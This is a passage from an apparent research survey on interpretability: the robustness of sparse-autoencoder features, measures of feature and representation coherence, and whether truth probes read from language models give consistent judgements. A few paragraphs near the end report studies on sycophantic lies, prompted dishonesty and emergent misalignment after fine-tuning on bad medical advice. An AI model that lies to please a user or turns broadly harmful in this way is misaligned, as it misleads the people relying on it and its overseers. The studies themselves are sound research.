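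Stable regions have the same limitation. Barriers separated real activations from artificial ones, but Finlayson and colleagues could not distinguish the two by how strongly the model responded to a small disturbance at the activation itself. A flat neighbourhood is therefore weak evidence that an activation represents anything. The result may depend on how researchers make the artificial activations, because Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found no plateaus around activations built from SAE latents.

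A model's activations can change while its output stays the same. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), researchers disturbed the activations of one of two sentences. Over a range of strengths, the models could detect the disturbance and still answer simple questions about the sentences.

Sensitivity alone is no better as a test of meaning. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with a high p, and in preliminary experiments they found some that did not otherwise behave like features. But a feature has to be sensitive to the property it represents. If a latent for safety claims stayed exactly the same when the single word "not" was added to "the bridge is safe", it would miss an important change in meaning.

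A useful test therefore needs changes that should affect the feature as well as changes that should not. Suppose one latent is active on 95 per cent of reworded passages about rivers and 94 per cent of other passages, while another is active on 80 per cent and 1 per cent. The first is more stable, but only the second is useful for detecting rivers. Which changes are irrelevant also depends on the feature. A latent for words that begin with "st" should become active when "stream" replaces "river", so some of the drop in overlap that Li and colleagues found with synonyms may come from latents that were working correctly.

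## What makes a feature or a representation coherent?

If an animal is a bird, we can be fairly sure that it has feathers, wings and a beak. We can infer almost nothing about an object from its being on someone's list of things to save from a fire, which might include a passport, a cat and a violin. Psychologists call "bird" the more coherent concept because its instances and their properties seem to belong together. Features differ in a similar way. A latent for rivers has a recognisable subject, while one for both closing brackets and the last words of poems does not seem to. Coherence in this sense is separate from whether a model's judgements agree with one another.

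### What holds a concept together?

Similarity explains coherence only if we already know which properties count and how much weight each one gets, because any two objects have countless properties in common. Birds resemble one another more than they resemble other things, but that judgment depends on which properties we compare. A zebra and a pedestrian crossing, for example, share the properties of being striped and of not being prime numbers.

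A second answer is that people group things with the help of informal theories. We group gills, fins and a streamlined body together because we think they all help a fish live in water. The theory picks out the relevant properties, which similarity alone could not do. But theories consist of propositions, which consist of concepts, so explaining concepts by theories may be circular. This answer also doesn't explain where the theories come from.

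Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors (2024), in *Conceptual Coherence*, defend a third answer, that a concept is coherent if its properties vary together. Among birds, beak shape goes with diet and diet goes with habitat, so knowing one helps predict the others. They use this to reinterpret an experiment that seemed to favour the theory-based answer. People judged a bird that lives near the ocean and eats fish to be more typical than one that is white and eats fish, although the two pairs of properties occur together about equally often. The usual explanation is that people see a causal link between living near the ocean and eating fish, but the result also fits Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors's explanation, that living near the ocean belongs to a larger cluster of properties because it also goes with diving and swimming.

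Their account comes with a measure. Each instance of a concept is a point in a space whose dimensions are properties, such as the colour, sweetness and size of a strawberry. Coherence is the share of the total variance that lies along the first principal component, the direction in which the points vary most:

coherence = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)

Here λ₁ is the variance along that direction, and λ₂ to λ_d are the variances along the other principal components. Strawberries become redder, sweeter and larger together, so their points lie close to a line, which we could call ripeness. If the three variances are 8, 1.5 and 0.5, coherence is 8/(8 + 1.5 + 0.5) = 0.8.

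Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors say the score ranges from 0, for randomly scattered points, to 1, for points on a line. But with three dimensions it can't fall below ⅓, because the largest of three variances is at least a third of their sum, and with one dimension it is always 1. Scores are therefore comparable only between concepts with the same number of dimensions.

Two unrelated clusters can also get a high score. Suppose their centres are 10 units apart and each has a variance of 1 in all three directions. The variance along the line that joins them is 26, out of a total of 28, so coherence is 0.93. By this measure, a latent for brackets and the ends of poems could score higher than the concept of a strawberry. Such a latent would not count as a concept in the wider theory of conceptual spaces, which requires a concept to be a convex region, meaning that it contains every point between any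 two of its members.

Tigers cause the opposite problem, because they differ so little from one another that there is hardly any variation to measure. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors therefore propose measuring variance from the centre of the whole space of objects instead of from the average tiger. A cluster with a variance of 1 in each of three directions then scores 0.98 instead of ⅓ if it is 10 units from that centre. But any tight cluster far from the centre gets a high score, and a tight cluster is just a group of similar things. The measure also needs a weight for each property, so both questions that were difficult for the similarity account apply here too.

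### Do groups of neurons respond to the same thing?

Measures for networks can use the dimensions of the activation space, so they don't require first choosing which properties count. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, called a group of neurons in an image classifier coherent if the neurons responded to related features of the input. An algorithm grouped neurons that had strong connections to each other or, in another version, neurons whose activity was correlated.

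To test this, a program adjusts the pixels of an image until it drives the whole group as strongly as possible:

score = the largest value of Σ |aᵢ(x)| that any image x produces

The sum runs over the neurons in the group, and aᵢ(x) is neuron i's value before the network sets negative values to zero. If one image can activate all the neurons at once, they probably detect related things. Filan compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

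In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the groups with correlated activity scored roughly twice as high as random groups. In VGG-16, a larger classifier trained on ImageNet, they typically scored about 10 to 15 per cent higher. In small convolutional networks for handwritten digits, the typical group scored no higher than a random one.

Filan also tested whether groups specialised in particular classes. If a group's neurons all help to recognise cats, removing the group should reduce accuracy on cats more than on trucks. In most of the networks, removing a group affected the classes more evenly than removing random neurons did. The groups therefore seem coherent with respect to visual features, which many classes may share, rather than the classes themselves.

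Redundancy may explain some of the coherence. An algorithm that groups neurons with correlated activity will put near-duplicates together, and one image can easily activate them all. Filan argues that redundancy doesn't explain all of the coherence, partly because groups based on connections were often just as coherent. In the CIFAR-10 networks, though, groups based on correlation were much more coherent. Filan's other argument relies on networks trained without regularisation, which should contain less redundancy. But the thesis gives identical figures for these networks in the removal test and the image test, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake.

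Another weakness of the score is that it adds up absolute values. A neuron driven far below zero outputs nothing, but it counts as much as one driven equally far above zero. A high score therefore shows that one image strongly affects the neurons, but some of them may output nothing in response.

### Coherent matrices

In *Learning Coherent Representations* (ICML 2026), Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues define coherence for all of a layer's features at once. They arrange the activations in a table M of non-negative numbers, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. Two inputs are close if their rows are similar, meaning they activate the same features to similar degrees. Two features are close if their columns are similar.

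The first condition is locality. For feature j, each input gets a weight that depends on how strongly it activates the feature:

vᵢ = Mᵢⱼ² / (M₁ⱼ² + M₂ⱼ² + …)

The weighted average of the rows, ψⱼ = Σ vᵢrᵢ, is the centre of the feature, where rᵢ is the row for input i. The feature's variance is the weighted average of the squared distances from this centre:

Var(j) = Σ vᵢ‖rᵢ − ψⱼ‖²

A small variance means the feature responds to inputs that are close together. Swapping rows and columns gives a variance for each input, which is small if the features active on that input are close together. The table is ε-local if none of these variances exceeds ε. Gaukstad and colleagues divide all distances by the average distance between pairs so they can use the same ε for inputs and features.

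The second condition is covering. It requires each input to lie near the centres of the features it activates:

Cov(i) = Σ wⱼ‖rᵢ − ψⱼ‖²

Here wⱼ is the share of feature j in input i, again calculated from squared activations. A matching condition applies to each feature. The table is ε-covered if none of these values exceeds ε, and ε-coherent if it is both ε-local and ε-covered. Roughly, each input is described well by at least one feature, and each feature is needed for at least one input.

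Gaukstad and colleagues prove that in a coherent table, the inputs and the features have similar overall shapes. We can describe the shape of a set of points by linking all pairs closer than some distance t and tracking how separate pieces join and loops appear and close as t grows. If the table is ε-coherent, the inputs and the features go through nearly the same changes, at values of t that differ by at most √ε. The proof assumes that replacing inputs by the weighted averages of their features, or the reverse, never increases the distance between two points. This was nearly always true in the experiments. The guarantee is fairly coarse, because an ε of 0.15 allows differences in t of up to 0.39 times the average distance.

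Photographs of an object from every angle form a circle, since a full turn returns to the starting view. In a coherent representation, each feature covers a connected arc of this circle, neighbouring features cover overlapping arcs, and the features themselves form a circle. The idea comes from neuroscience. Some cells in a rat's brain each fire when it faces a particular range of directions, so researchers can tell which way the rat is facing from the cells that are active.

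### Why sparsity does not make a feature coherent

Sparsity limits how many inputs activate a feature, but not which ones. Suppose a network's activations for the twelve months lie evenly around a circle. One feature is active only for January and February, and another, equally sparse, is active only for January and July. If we ignore the features' own small effect on the circle, the first has a variance of 0.035 and the second a variance of 0.52.

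A sparsity penalty can make features less local than no penalty. Gaukstad and colleagues trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on images of the digit 6 in 72 rotations. The locality score, where lower means more local, was 1.11 with no penalty, 3.67 with a standard sparsity penalty and 0.15 with a penalty for incoherence.

A concept whose instances are scattered across a representation can't have a single coherent feature. The network has to move the instances closer together or split the concept into several features, each for a group of neighbouring instances. Splitting "things to save from a fire" might give one feature for documents, one for pets and one for musical instruments, but none for the whole category. Losing the whole category could matter for some tasks. Words that begin with L have little in common in meaning, for example, but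 a model has to represent them as a group to write alliterative verse.

Whether instances are scattered also depends on the space in which distance is measured. A grid cell in the brain fires at many regularly spaced spots in a room, so its inputs are scattered in the room. But the activity of a whole population of grid cells lies on a doughnut-shaped surface, and each cell covers one region of that surface. Gaukstad and colleagues measure distances within the network's own representation, so their score can't be used to tell whether the network has put unrelated inputs next to each other. Shuffling which input belongs to which row would leave every number in the definition unchanged.

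### Training a network to be coherent

The training objective, called Coh, penalises variances and covering values above a target of 0.1. It applies only to the worst inputs and features in each batch (15 of each in the autoencoder experiments). The target is above zero because perfect coherence is possible only if the inputs fall into completely separate groups with no differences within each group.

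For the rotated digits, Gaukstad and colleagues measured how narrow a range of angles each feature responds to. They treated each activation as an arrow that points in the direction of the image's angle, added the arrows, and divided the length of the result by the total activation:

MRL = |Σ cᵢe^(iθᵢ)| / Σ cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the feature's activation on image i and θᵢ is the angle. (The i in the exponent is the imaginary unit, which turns an angle into an arrow.) The result is 1 if the feature responds to a single angle and 0 if it responds equally to two opposite ones. Features trained with Coh averaged 0.88, the score of a feature that responds evenly over an arc of about 100 degrees. All of them passed a threshold of 0.5, compared with 63 per cent of features trained with the sparsity penalty and 44 per cent of those trained with no penalty. But the Coh features were less sparse, with about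 33 per cent active on a typical image, against 20 per cent with the sparsity penalty.

Training on two digits, 3 and 7, gave less predictable results. In some runs the digits formed separate circles. In others they merged into one, so that a feature responded to 3s and 7s at the same tilt and the representation no longer distinguished the two digits. Coherence was almost the same in all ten runs, so it doesn't by itself determine which distinctions a network keeps. Adding the sparsity penalty to Coh reliably separated the digits but raised reconstruction error by about half.

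Gaukstad and colleagues also trained a small version of BERT with a vocabulary of 2,000 words and 256 features to represent them. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the ten words that most strongly activated each feature and asked whether all ten belonged to one category. On average across five runs, 88 features passed with Coh and none without it. These included features for years, numbers and verbs of speaking. Coh barely changed the model's accuracy at predicting missing words, which was 52.4 per cent with it and 53.3 per cent without it.

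The improvement is large, but the result of zero is partly due to a strict test. One feature failed even though eight of its top ten words were place names (Scotland, Australia, Wales, Cardiff, Ireland, Virginia, India and Pennsylvania). The other two were "moving" and "located". About two-thirds of the features trained with Coh also failed, and many of the others overlapped. In the first run, 19 of the 81 successful features were for numbers or years.

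The experiment also showed that a network can improve its score by moving two large groups of words far apart, such as verbs and everything else, without making either group more orderly. This happens because the score is relative to the average distance between points. To prevent it, the researchers also calculated the penalty within small neighbourhoods.

The method in *Learning Coherent Representations* is an addition to training. The experiments do not show whether features that SAEs extract from an existing language model are coherent in this sense.

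### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network could have coherent features and still be badly organised as a whole. For example, it might have one mechanism for adding prices and a separate one for adding distances. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that this disorder may be common and that good performance can hide it.

The comparison is between networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Each internal neuron also has a value at every pixel, so we can display its behaviour as a picture too. Together, these pictures show everything the network computes, which is impossible for a language model because it has too many possible inputs.

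The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. An evolutionary algorithm then made variations of the networks that generated the chosen pictures. Visitors didn't have to aim for a particular picture. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted its network into a standard layered form, then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. The two networks' outputs looked identical.

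The networks' internal representations were very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the shape of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The neurons of the trained network showed irregular patches, and clear symmetry appeared only in the output. Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the mouth or closed one eye, and the picture remained recognisably a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning.

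They call the evolved network's organisation a unified factored representation and the trained network's a fractured entangled one. A representation is unified if the network uses a single mechanism for each capability wherever it needs that capability, and fractured if several disconnected mechanisms do the same job. It is factored if independent capabilities have separate mechanisms, and entangled if changing one also changes another. A representation can be fractured or entangled without being both. For example, a network with a separate mechanism for each eye, neither of which affects anything else, is fractured but not entangled. One that controls both eyes with a single mechanism that also moves the jaw is unified but entangled.

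The fractured entangled representation hypothesis holds that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured, entangled representations, including in large models. Kumar and colleagues do not attribute this to gradient descent alone. A 2011 experiment used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to evolve networks to match given pictures, and these networks were larger than the originals. The order of discovery may also matter. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything resembled a skull, so later changes could build on it.

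The researchers also looked for order along principal components and random directions in weight space, rather than only in single neurons, and the trained network was still disordered. A harder objection to dismiss is that nothing in the task pushes a network to be organised. The network has to draw only one skull, and training doesn't reward it for keeping the picture skull-like when a weight changes. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training one network on many skulls might lead it to learn symmetry as a general rule, but they leave this for future work.

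### Putting a number on the difference

Kumar and colleagues judged the pictures by eye. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, turned the test into a score. They change each non-zero weight slightly, one at a time, and ask a vision-language model whether the picture still shows, for example, a skull. The score is the share of weights for which it answers yes:

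compositional score = (weights that pass) / (non-zero weights)

This is a different property from compositionality in the sense of a short description in terms of reusable parts.

Do and colleagues used the score to test whether removing connections can make trained networks more orderly. They found pairs of neurons in the same layer that produced nearly the same picture, removed one neuron from each pair, and trained the rest further. This reduced one skull network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons looked more symmetric. Removing similar neurons gave scores from 0.05 to 0.28, depending on the picture and the training method, which were well below the scores of the evolved originals. Networks cut to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored 0 on the skull, a butterfly and an apple. The score also peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture.

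This is evidence that the wiring matters as well as the training procedure. Do and colleagues' theoretical explanation is less convincing. They argue that at the best depth and width, nearly all networks that fit the picture are compositional, but their own upper bound on this share is under two billionths for a target made of seven parts with two inputs each.

The score also captures only part of what "unified" and "factored" mean. Weights that have no effect pass, as do weights that make a meaningful change, such as opening the skull's mouth. A network that averaged a hundred separate copies of the same drawing mechanism would be extremely fractured, but nearly all its weights might pass because averaging would mask an error in any one copy. A better score would reward weights that make one meaningful change and penalise duplicates.

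### Can training encourage order?

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective instead of the network's architecture. Their method, the unified factored organizer (UFO), is an autoencoder that learns to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations during training. The main network is trained both to perform its task and to produce activations that the autoencoder can easily reconstruct. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so this discourages disordered activations. Two of the researchers also worked on the 2025 paper.

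A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had internal pictures that, judged again by eye, followed the butterfly's structure more closely than those of an ordinary network with almost the same output. A second experiment tested whether the method speeds up grokking on division modulo 97, by counting the training steps a transformer needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy on problems outside its training data. The best version of the method cut the median number of steps by a factor of about 12 compared with weight decay alone, a standard penalty on large weights that is known to speed up grokking. Without weight decay, the method cut the number of steps by a factor of more than 100.

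The grokking result shows that a penalty on irregular activations can greatly affect learning, but it is only indirect evidence about unified and factored representations. Ordinary networks also reach regular solutions on this task if they train for long enough, and the comparison counts the transformer's training steps but not the autoencoder's additional computing. Compressibility is also an imperfect proxy for good organisation, as Kumar and colleagues argued. For example, the shortest description of one picture of a skull doesn't need a separate control for closing an eye, because the eye never closes in the picture.

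### Evidence that transformers separate independent factors

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic picture and defines "factored" in a way that allows exact predictions. Suppose a text could be in one of three languages and on one of three topics. A model could track the probability of each of the nine combinations, which takes eight numbers because the probabilities sum to 1. If language and topic are independent given the text so far, the model can instead track two numbers for the language and two for the topic. For example, if the probability of French is 0.7 and the probability of cooking is 0.5, the probability of a French text about cooking is their product, 0.35, so the model doesn't have to store it.

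The number of dimensions saved by tracking factors separately grows quickly with the number of factors. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from five hidden processes, each of which takes two numbers to track. Tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking the processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. Each of the 432 possible tokens combined one output from every process, but nothing in the token itself showed this, so the transformer could learn that there were five processes only from the sequences.

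After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the activations. A model that tracked every combination would have needed 135. Varying one process at a time changed the activations in nearly perpendicular subspaces, one for each process. Larger models gave similar results, even when they had more than enough dimensions to track every combination.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so the processes are no longer independent given the sequence, and tracking them separately loses information. The transformers' representations still had about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When there was a lot of noise, the transformers later added dimensions and predicted better. This suggests that transformers tend to separate factors early in training even when a less separated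 representation would predict better.

The paper presents its results as a reason for optimism in response to Kumar and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things. Shai and colleagues show that independent factors occupy separate directions in the activations, but not that a single mechanism computes each factor, so the result supports "factored" more than "unified". The remaining 5 per cent of the variance could also contain information about combinations, since a feature can matter a great deal to a network and still account for very little variance. The transformers also had practically unlimited examples, while Kumar and colleagues expect fracturing mainly where examples are scarce.

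### Do the results apply to large models?

For large language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on behaviour. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this as evidence that it had separate procedures for adding different kinds of objects. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They reply that more training could remove such mistakes while leaving the model fractured inside, as the skull network shows. That is possible, but it means that mistakes support their hypothesis while correct answers don't count against it.

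Evidence from inside a network is more useful. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. The transformer had learned many local rules for updating the board instead of general ones. One rule applied only if someone had just played on square A4 and squares B4 and C4 were occupied. This looks like fracturing, even though the network had seen a great deal of data. But it is a small model of a single game, and learning many special cases could be reasonable for a network that has to compute the board in a fixed number of layers.

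The small experiments also suggest opposite trends as models grow. Do and colleagues found that the orderly structure disappeared when one network had to draw three different pictures, which would be discouraging for models that learn millions of things at once. Shai and colleagues expect large models to be under more pressure to separate factors, because the number of combinations grows exponentially while the number of dimensions is limited, and they call it plausible that their result extends to such models. But their largest transformers had 480 dimensions and learned from artificial sequences, and the networks Do and colleagues studied had no attention and didn't process language.

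## Do a model's internal judgements of truth agree with one another?

Belief coherence is the degree to which the truth judgements that a probe reads from a language model's activations fit together. If the probe rates both a statement and its negation as probably true, we are unsure what the model believes, just as we would be unsure what a person believes if they said that a shop was open and a minute later that it was closed.

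### Three standards

A set of yes-or-no beliefs is logically consistent if they could all be true at once. The probability axioms apply to credences, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how strongly someone believes something. For example, the credences in a statement and its negation have to sum to 1, and "A and B" can't have a higher credence than A alone.

A model can have logically consistent beliefs without obeying the probability axioms, and vice versa. Suppose a model believes any statement to which it gives a credence above 0.5. Credences of 0.9 in a statement and 0.3 in its negation violate the axioms, but the model believes only the statement, so its beliefs don't contradict each other. Now suppose the model is certain that exactly one of three suspects is guilty, and gives a credence of ⅓ to each suspect's guilt. These credences obey the axioms, but the model believes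 that each suspect is innocent and also that one of them is guilty, which can't all be true. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox, after a version with lottery tickets.

Epistemologists often expect more of coherent beliefs, namely that they support each other. "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" and "copper conducts electricity" are consistent, but neither makes the other more likely. In 1999, the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed measuring support by how much more often two statements are true together than they would be if they were independent:

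coherence = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

Suppose "it rained last night" and "the grass is wet" each have a probability of 0.5, and the probability that both are true is 0.4. Their coherence is 0.4/(0.5 × 0.5) = 1.6. If "it rained last night" and "the sky was clear all night" also have a probability of 0.5 each, but the probability that both are true is only 0.05, their coherence is 0.05/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2. A score of 1 means that neither statement makes the other more or less likely. Both sets of probabilities obey the probability axioms, so someone can hold beliefs that count against each other without violating the axioms.

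Different measures of coherence can rank the same pairs of beliefs in opposite orders. David Glass and Erik Olsson independently proposed measuring how far two statements overlap by dividing P(A and B) by P(A or B), which gives at most 1. If two statements each have a probability of 0.9 and are both true with probability 0.85, their overlap is 0.89, but Shogenji's measure gives 1.05, barely above the value of 1 for independent statements. If each has a probability of 0.01 and both are true with probability 0.001, the overlap is only 0.05, but Shogenji's measure gives 10.

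Tests of language models mostly use the first two standards. Applying Shogenji's measure to a model would require a reliable estimate of its credence in "A and B", which probes may not be able to provide.

An early test of logical consistency used only a model's answers. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked models sets of three questions, such as whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. They counted only the sets where the model answered yes to the first two questions, and scored it as coherent if it also answered yes to the third and incoherent if it answered no. A model that answers yes to everything would therefore get a perfect score, so the results need to be read together with accuracy.

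### How a truth probe is trained

Researchers train a truth probe like any other probe, using statements labelled true or false. They record the activation at the last token, because only there has the model processed the whole statement. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, compare three kinds of truth probe. The simplest is logistic regression:

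p = σ(α + β·h)

Here h is the activation, β is a list of weights, α is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. The mass-mean probe instead subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and uses the result as the truth direction. The third probe also accounts for whether a statement contains a negation, because affirmative and negated statements can form separate clusters.

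Truth probes pick up something the model has learned, rather than simply inventing a truth direction. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. With Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights, all four separated new true statements from false ones perfectly. With random weights, they scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

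Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, showed how to train a probe without labels, by using coherence itself as the training signal. They turn each question into a pair of opposite statements and look for a direction along which the probabilities of the two sum to 1. The penalty for a pair is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ is the probability of the statement and p⁻ that of its negation. If these are 0.8 and 0.5, they sum to 1.3 and the first term is 0.3² = 0.09. The second term is there because a probe could otherwise get a perfect score by answering 0.5 to everything. It adds 0.25 in this example.

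Even a perfect score doesn't establish which end of the direction means "true". If a probe gives 0.95 to every truth and 0.05 to every falsehood, swapping the two numbers throughout doesn't change the penalty. A probe can also score well by tracking any other property that a statement has exactly when its negation lacks it.

### Four conditions for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for judging whether such a direction represents belief. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

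The first is accuracy, meaning that the readings should mostly be right on subjects the model ought to know about. One reason to attribute beliefs to a model is that true beliefs would explain why it performs well. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth. For example, most true statements in a test set are also easy to verify online.

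The second criterion, coherence, requires the readings to obey logic and the probability axioms, at least approximately. It also requires the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and usable readings for combinations of statements. If the readings changed with the wording, we couldn't say what the model believed about the cup. We can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the model's probabilities for even and odd should still sum to 1.

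Coherence alone is not enough to identify a model's beliefs, because other properties are coherent too. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include "believed by most Westerners" and "true at world w", where w is a possible world other than ours. If most Westerners believe a statement, most of them presumably don't believe its negation, so a probe for what most Westerners believe could keep Burns and colleagues' penalty low.

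Additional logical tests would rule out some of these impostors. If 60 per cent of people believe A and 60 per cent believe B, as few as 20 per cent may believe both, so a feature that tracks majority opinion can label A and B true but "A and B" false. But no logical test can rule out "true at world w", because the statements that are true in a possible world are consistent with one another, however different that world is from ours. Ruling it out requires checking the feature's accuracy against the actual world.

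The third criterion is uniformity, which means that the same decoding method should work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job candidates. This matters because we most want to read a model's beliefs on subjects for which we have no labelled examples. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. A model could track truth separately for each subject, but then we would not know where in the model to find its beliefs about a new subject.

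The last criterion is use, which closely matches Harding's. It is harder to test for truth than for grammatical number, where we know how the output should change, because an honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from accurate beliefs but give opposite answers. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest tasks with a clear goal. It would be evidence of use if a model recommends an umbrella for staying dry, but recommends a newspaper after we push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false".

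### Negation, "and" and "or"

Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier work shows that a probe that meets only the accuracy criterion can fail on negated statements. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell published probes that did very well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the layer and the training method. Accuracy fell even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

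One possible explanation is that the probes had partly learned whether the words in a statement go together. "Paris" and "capital of France" go together even in the false statement "Paris is not the capital of France." This property therefore coincides with truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones.

Bao and colleagues later found that the result depends heavily on the model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on negated statements about the same topic, for six topics:

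| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The trend is clear, but to pass, a probe only had to rank a random true statement above a random false one more than half the time. It could therefore pass while making many mistakes.

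Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements, both affirmative and negated, and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe passed on every topic, but on three topics the probes did noticeably better with "and" than with "or".

These tests measure accuracy on compound statements, and a probe can pass them without being coherent. Suppose a probe assigns 0.95 to every true conjunction and 0.70 to every false one, which ranks them perfectly. If it assigns 0.20 to one part of a false conjunction, it gives the conjunction a higher probability than that part, which violates the axioms of probability. To test coherence, researchers would have to compare the probe's readings for each compound statement with those for its parts.

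A model might also represent whether a single statement contradicts itself. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) ran Gemma 3 4B on 85 prompts built from 17 philosophical cases, such as square circles and the sentence "This sentence is false". A probe separated coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. The study is small, and all the coherent statements were control sentences, which may have differed from the others in ways other than coherence. Lee did not test whether the model uses the information. In its own answers, the model recognised only 41 per cent of the coherent statements as coherent.

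### One truth direction or several?

The best evidence on uniformity comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But the probes scored about 0.55, close to chance, on sycophantic lies, in which the model replaces its own answer with one that a supposedly expert user prefers.

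They had the same score, 0.55, on a dataset in which the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements counted as lies. A probe that detected literal truth would misclassify nearly every statement and score close to 0, while one that detected honesty would score close to 1. The score of 0.55 suggests that the probes detected neither reliably.

A model may have a common representation of truth even if probes transfer poorly between datasets. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it worked well on all of them. They then removed the general directions from the activations and found others that worked for one kind of truth but were near chance elsewhere. They conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of both.

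The general direction best met the uniformity criterion, but it did not help the model answer correctly in an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. Ying and colleagues pushed the activations along each direction and measured the odds of the correct answer to a factual question against a wrong one. The specific directions raised the odds by about 5 per cent on average, and the general direction lowered them by about 7 per cent. These effects are small, and the test covered only factual questions, while the general direction also had to fit sycophantic lies.

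### When the model plays a role, or "true" changes its meaning

A language model playing Darwin can assert that light travels through the ether. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B fifteen historical personas to test whether role-playing also changes the models' internal truth readings. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports these readings on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

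Prompting Llama to adopt a persona made it identify as that persona every time, but barely changed the probes' truth scores. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character raised the scores of falsehoods the persona would have believed by only 0.05. When challenged on such a claim, the fine-tuned model defended it 14 per cent of the time. More intensive character training changed the scores more, and the model then defended such claims 62 per cent of the time.

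The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data makes a model behave badly in general. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, readings for statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The truth direction also changed. Its cosine similarity with the original was about 0.58, compared with about 0.97 after ordinary persona fine-tuning, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered model.

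The results for prompting and light fine-tuning suggest that a model can assert one thing while representing another, so what it says in character isn't necessarily evidence of incoherent beliefs. But the probes may also measure something other than belief. After persona fine-tuning, the average reading for the persona's falsehoods was 0.43, so it must have been about 0.38 beforehand, well above the reading of 0 for an ordinary false statement. A probe that partly tracked how plausible a sentence sounds would produce this pattern, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might be tracking coherence or likelihood.

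Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested how a probe's judgements change when more statements are labelled true. They used statements that are neither true nor false of the real world, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", from a cartoon, and "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", which they invented. They relabelled one group of these as true, retrained the probe, and measured the share of real truths it no longer classified as true. Across 21 models, the median share was below 2 per cent for cities, 4 per cent for medical uses of drugs and 8 per cent for word definitions.

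Dies and colleagues also put 100 of the relabelled statements in a prompt and asked the model directly about real truths. The losses were far larger than before. With invented statements about cities, the typical model no longer accepted about half of the truths it had accepted before. With fictional statements, the share was 17 to 27 per cent. They suggest that unfamiliar material is more disruptive.

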